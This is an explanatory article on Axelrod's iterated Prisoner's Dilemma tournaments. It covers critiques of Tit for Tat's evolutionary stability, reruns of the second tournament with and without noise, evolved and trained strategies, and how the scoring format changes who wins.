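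Tit for Two Tats still cooperates, but other mutants can undermine cooperation. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how constant cooperation can spread by chance in a population of Tit for Tat, because the two do equally well. At *w* = .9, constant defection can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, because a defector earns 14 points from Tit for Tat and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 30. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilized in a similar way, however sophisticated the strategies are. They expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection, at a rate that depends on which mutations occur. Hoffmann found such swings in his simulations over thousands of generations.

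Ties like these can disappear if players sometimes make mistakes, because an accidental defection reveals who retaliates. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit for Tat does not meet this condition when *w* is above 2/3, because both players would earn more if an accidental defection went unpunished.

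### Why Tit for Tat in particular?

Binmore's main complaint is that game theorists already knew cooperation could be stable. In the 1950s they had proved the folk theorem, under which a repeated game has equilibria for a vast range of outcomes, from full cooperation to constant defection, when the future matters enough. Showing that Tit for Tat is one of these equilibria does not explain why a population would reach it instead of another. Binmore credits Axelrod with making evolution the standard way to approach that question, but he rejects Axelrod's answer.

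Linster's evidence comes from simulations with different starting populations. One began with all 26 rules that a machine with at most two internal states can follow. Friedman's unforgiving rule, which had finished 52nd in Axelrod's tournament, took more than half of that population across a wide range of starting shares. A rule could therefore succeed there without forgiveness, one of the four properties Axelrod credited for Tit for Tat's success.

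Binmore also disputes the value of niceness. In long simulations with mutation, Daniel Probst found that the early success of rules like Tit for Tat did not last, and that rules which start by defecting eventually took over. The simplest such rule, Tat for Tit, defects until the other player defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. Two copies defect once and cooperate from then on, so the rule loses little against itself, and it can exploit an unconditional cooperator for the whole game. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, report that Pavlov, which follows the same rule but opens by cooperating, did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation.

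Axelrod replied that rules like Tat for Tit would die out along with the players they exploit, as Harrington's program had. Binmore answers that constant defection would die out this way, but Tat for Tit can support itself. When it meets Tit for Tat, the two repeat a three-move cycle that earns each 2 points a move. Each earns about 3 with its own kind, so whichever is common enough at the start can keep the other out. The extinction of Harrington's program therefore doesn't show that every rule that defects first will die out.

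Hoffmann is more favourable. He finds that cooperation evolved under many assumptions in the later simulations, although often through conditional rules other than Tit for Tat. In his view, Axelrod wanted to identify the conditions that favour cooperation, not to show that it was inevitable, and much of the later research tested factors that Axelrod had already listed.

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak defended a weaker version of the stability claim in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997). They accepted that no strategy passes the strict test and that infinitely many pass a looser one, which requires only that no small group of mutants can outscore the established strategy. But they compared how large a share of the population each strategy needs to hold its position. When the future matters enough, the strategies that need the smallest share are nice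 and retaliatory.

Axelrod's own figures illustrate the difference. At *w* = .9, with players meeting at random, Tit for Tat outscores constant defection once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, so defectors need more than 16/17 to keep it out. Tit for Tat needs a larger share to hold off cleverer invaders. Bendor and Swistak's result also applies to Friedman's unforgiving rule, so it supports niceness and retaliation without favouring Tit for Tat over other rules that have both.

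## What reruns of the tournament found

Axelrod ran the second tournament only once. Some entries chose their moves partly at random, so another entry might have won with different random numbers. Vincent Knight and colleagues tested this in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* by running the tournament 25,000 times with the entrants' own code. Tit for Tat again had the highest average score, but it won only 63.2 per cent of the runs.

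### The surviving code

Knight recalls asking Axelrod whether any of the original programs still existed. Axelrod no longer had those from the first tournament, but he had put the second tournament's online. The posted code differs somewhat from what he ran in 1980. In *TourExec-Doc*, Axelrod (1996) describes adapting the rules to a newer compiler, in a program that could also add noise (a small chance of error). Knight and colleagues changed this code only enough to make it run again, and used the same five game lengths as Axelrod.

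| Rule | Points a move, 1980 | Points a move, reruns | Rank, 1980 | Rank, reruns | Reruns won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.879 | 2.878 | 1 | 1 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2.873 | 2.791 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Borufsen | 2.859 | 2.861 | 3 | 2 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 2.833 | 2.826 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| William Adams | 2.828 | 2.826 | 5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Harrington | 2.818 | 2.826 | 8 | 5 | 2.3% |

Most rules finished within three places of their original rank, and Roger Hotz's entry came last again. Axelrod's single run therefore gave a good indication of how the rules compared and produced the most likely winner. But another rule, usually Otto Borufsen's, came first in more than a third of the reruns.

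The regression on five representatives explains 95.7 per cent of the variance in the new scores, about as much as it did in the old ones. Knight and colleagues give the original figure as .979, but Axelrod's 1984 book reports that number as the correlation *r*, not *r*².

### What happened to Champion's rule

Danny Champion's rule was the only leading entry whose score changed much. After its first 25 moves, it defects only if the other player has just defected, has cooperated on fewer than 60 per cent of moves so far, and has a cooperation rate lower than a random number between 0 and 1.

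The program calculates that rate by counting the other player's cooperative moves, but it never sets the count to zero at the start of a game. Such counts had to persist between moves for the rules to work, so Axelrod tells users in his notes to choose a compiler setting that preserves them. That setting can also carry a count over into the next game. If Champion's program started a game with a count of 150, it would treat even a constant defector as cooperative for well over 200 moves.

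Nobody knows whether the count carried over from one game to the next in 1980. If Axelrod ran each game separately, it would have started at zero every time. Knight and colleagues corrected the error for their reruns. They also tried a version of the rule written from Axelrod's published description, and Champion's entry still showed the largest change in rank among the leaders. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, since Champion's rule outscored the second- or third-placed rule in only one of the 25,000 runs. Axelrod may have used a version of the program that has not survived, or his compiler may have handled the code differently.

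Without Champion's high score, Tit for Tat's closest rival is Borufsen's rule. The average gap between them is about 2.6 points a game, three times the 0.85 points by which Tit for Tat beat Champion's rule in 1980.

### How Borufsen's rule works

Borufsen's rule normally plays much like Tit for Tat, but it also has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. A single conciliatory move is enough to end a cycle of retaliation. In the first tournament, Tit for Tat fell into such a cycle with Joss's rule, and both would have gone back to cooperating if Tit for Tat had cooperated once when it was due to retaliate.

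Every 25 moves, the rule checks whether the other player seems to be random or to defect nearly all the time. If so, it switches to defecting. This is clearly right against RANDOM, where constant defection earns an average of 3 points a move and Tit for Tat earns 2.25.

These additions did not help enough to beat Tit for Tat in the original field. The rules in the reruns cooperated on 75 per cent of moves, and the leading ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other, so Borufsen's rule had few chances to restore cooperation. It has more when players make mistakes.

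### When players make mistakes

A single mistake can do lasting damage between two players who both use Tit for Tat. In this example, one of them means to cooperate on move 6 but defects by accident. The lower half of the table shows the same mistake by a player using a contrite version of Tit for Tat, which does not retaliate when its own mistake provoked the other player's defection:

| Move | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
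|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat (makes the mistake) | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| | | | | | |
| Contrite Tit for Tat (makes the mistake) | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | D | C | C |

In the first game, the players take turns defecting until another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. In a long enough game, all four outcomes of a move become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a move, however rare the mistakes are. The tournament's games are too short for the average to fall that far. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, two Tit for Tat players would average about 2.5 points a move over the five game lengths, compared with 3 without mistakes.

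Axelrod was the first to add noise to one of his tournaments. In his 1984 book, he describes rerunning the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive the other's choice. Players defected much more, but to his surprise Tit for Tat still won. It often got into long cycles of retaliation, but a second misperception could end them. Many of the other rules were less forgiving and recovered less often.

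That result was inconclusive because the rules in the first tournament recovered poorly from mistakes. Hoffmann cites several later studies in which noise hurt Tit for Tat and more forgiving rules did better. Wu and Axelrod (1995) added noise to the second tournament's rules and compared three remedies: a generous version of Tit for Tat, which lets some defections go unpunished; the contrite version; and Pavlov, which changes its choice after a low payoff. The generous version was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but the contrite version did even better against players that had.

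This fits how contrition and generosity work. Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes, so it works best when the other player can also correct theirs. Generosity can correct either player's mistakes, but an exploiter can take advantage of it.

Knight and colleagues then reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that each move would flip from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves. Mark Batell's entry, which had finished 47th in 1980, won. Tit for Tat dropped to 28th, while Borufsen's rule stayed in the top ten.

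The three Revised Downing entries, originally 38th, 40th and 42nd, came 6th, 7th and 10th. One reason may be that Tester could exploit them in 1980 only because they never defected against it, and with noise they would eventually defect by accident.

Friedman's unforgiving rule also rose, from 52nd to 40th, because noise hurt many of its rivals more. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, had warned that such a rule is highly vulnerable to noise, since one misunderstanding makes it defect for the rest of the game. That warning does apply to two players who would otherwise cooperate.

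Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not entirely fair to the entrants. Axelrod's rules did not mention noise, and many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected it. The noisy reruns therefore show how well the 1980 programs handle mistakes, but not who would have won a noisy tournament in 1980.

### New opponents

Axelrod's reweighted tournaments could include only rules that had been submitted. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), he overcame this limit by breeding new rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The new rules played against eight representatives of the second tournament, which together explained 98 per cent of the variance in its scores.

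Each new rule was a string of 70 choices between cooperation and defection. Sixty-four of them set the response to every possible history of the last three moves (4 × 4 × 4), and the other six supplied an assumed history for the start of a game. This allows 2⁷⁰ strings, or about 10²¹. Axelrod began with 20 random strings. In each generation, the higher-scoring rules had more offspring, which combined parts of two parents' strings and occasionally changed at random. He ran the experiment 40 times, for 50 generations each time.

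Most runs produced rules that closely resembled Tit for Tat and scored about as well. But in 11 of the 40, the typical rule did substantially better. These rules defected on the first move, and sometimes the second, and their later moves depended on how the other player reacted. They exploited the players they could, and usually managed to apologise to the rest and return to cooperation. They gained more from one exploitable representative than they lost with two others.

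Tester had used a similar strategy in 1980 and finished 46th, so the strategy could work but had been badly executed for that field. Axelrod did not think the evolved rules were better than Tit for Tat in general. They had adapted over many generations to a fixed set of opponents, and in an ecological simulation the player they exploited would have become rarer.

Knight and colleagues took a different approach and asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They had 209 other rules available in the Axelrod-Python library, and they tried every combination of one to four of them:

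| Rules added | Combinations | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen wins | An added rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Knight and colleagues describe the 85 per cent as an increase on Tit for Tat's 63 per cent in the plain reruns, but the two figures measure different things. The 63 per cent reflects luck from one run to the next. The 85 per cent means that Tit for Tat won with 177 of the 209 possible additions, apparently counting one winner for each addition, based on average scores. With nothing added, Tit for Tat always wins on average scores. Knight and colleagues do not explain why Tit for Tat's share rises again with four new rules.

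The newcomers hardly ever won, even though some of them were much stronger than Tit for Tat against other sets of opponents. Four newcomers make up only 6 per cent of a field of 67, so nearly all of their games were still against the 1980 entries. Knight takes this as evidence that the original field suited Tit for Tat unusually well, not that Tit for Tat is strong in general, and writes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

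The result changed when Knight and colleagues added the rules from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. Two generous rules, which sometimes cooperate after a defection, came first and third. Borufsen's rule came second, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

In a tournament of all 272 rules, Tit for Tat came 57th. Borufsen's rule did best among the 1980 entries, in 16th place, and 17 other 1980 entries also finished ahead of Tit for Tat. Eleven of the top 16 rules were computer-trained. The winner was a lookup table, the same general kind of rule Axelrod had evolved in 1987. Each of its moves depends on the other player's first two moves and each side's last two moves.

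The trained rules had an advantage, however. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that they learned by playing against the library's other rules, which made up most of the field in the 272-rule tournament. Axelrod's caution about his own evolved rules applies to them too. But training does not explain why so many of the 1980 entries overtook Tit for Tat, since their authors had never seen the new opponents either.

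Some of the old entries did even better with noise. The best of them came fifth of the 272 with a 1 per cent error rate and third with 5 per cent. Knight and colleagues suggest that the more sophisticated programs were too complex for the cooperative field of 1980, but that their extra features helped in harder conditions.

An earlier study by three of the same researchers had reached similar conclusions from thousands of tournaments with 195 rules. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises it. The study found no single best rule, but the successful ones had several properties in common, and these led to a revised version of Axelrod's advice:

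- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if there is no noise or the games are long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short games and being generous when there is noise.
- It is fine to be clever.
- Adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

The first and fourth points contradict Axelrod, who advised against envy and cleverness. The support for reciprocity is stronger, because that finding held when the opponents changed. But both studies used the same library, so they are not independent evidence about what works against other opponents.

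### Other formats and ways of scoring

A tournament's result also depends on how the organiser chooses the winner. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) examined this in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, using the published scores from the first tournament, not the second. Amnon Rapoport had co-written the program that finished sixth in the first tournament. He is a different person from Anatol Rapoport, who submitted Tit for Tat.

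One study divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of assigning the programs, Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent, and William Stein and Amnon Rapoport's won 24.8 per cent.

The reason is that both programs cooperated with Tit for Tat for the first 198 of the 200 moves and then defected, as the scores show. That gave them 600 points and Tit for Tat 595. Such small differences hardly mattered in the full tournament, but they could decide a final between three otherwise cooperative programs. In the second tournament, where entrants could not plan for the last move, a final between three nice rules would have been a tie.

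Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored, as many sports do. Tit for Tat came last, with no wins, and this ranking did not correlate significantly with the ranking by points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was negative (−.45). The choice of criterion therefore matters, but this is a weak objection to Axelrod's use of points. He had told entrants to maximise their points, and counting wins would favour a program that always defects, since no opponent can outscore it.

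Rapoport and colleagues' point about payoffs is harder to dismiss, because Axelrod used the same four values in both tournaments. They suggested trying 200 points for exploiting the other player, −200 for being exploited, 1 for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Tit for Tat would lose 200 points on its first move against a constant defector, more than it could earn from mutual cooperation in an average game of 151 moves. They thought Tit for Tat might not win under these payoffs, but they did not run the tournament with them.
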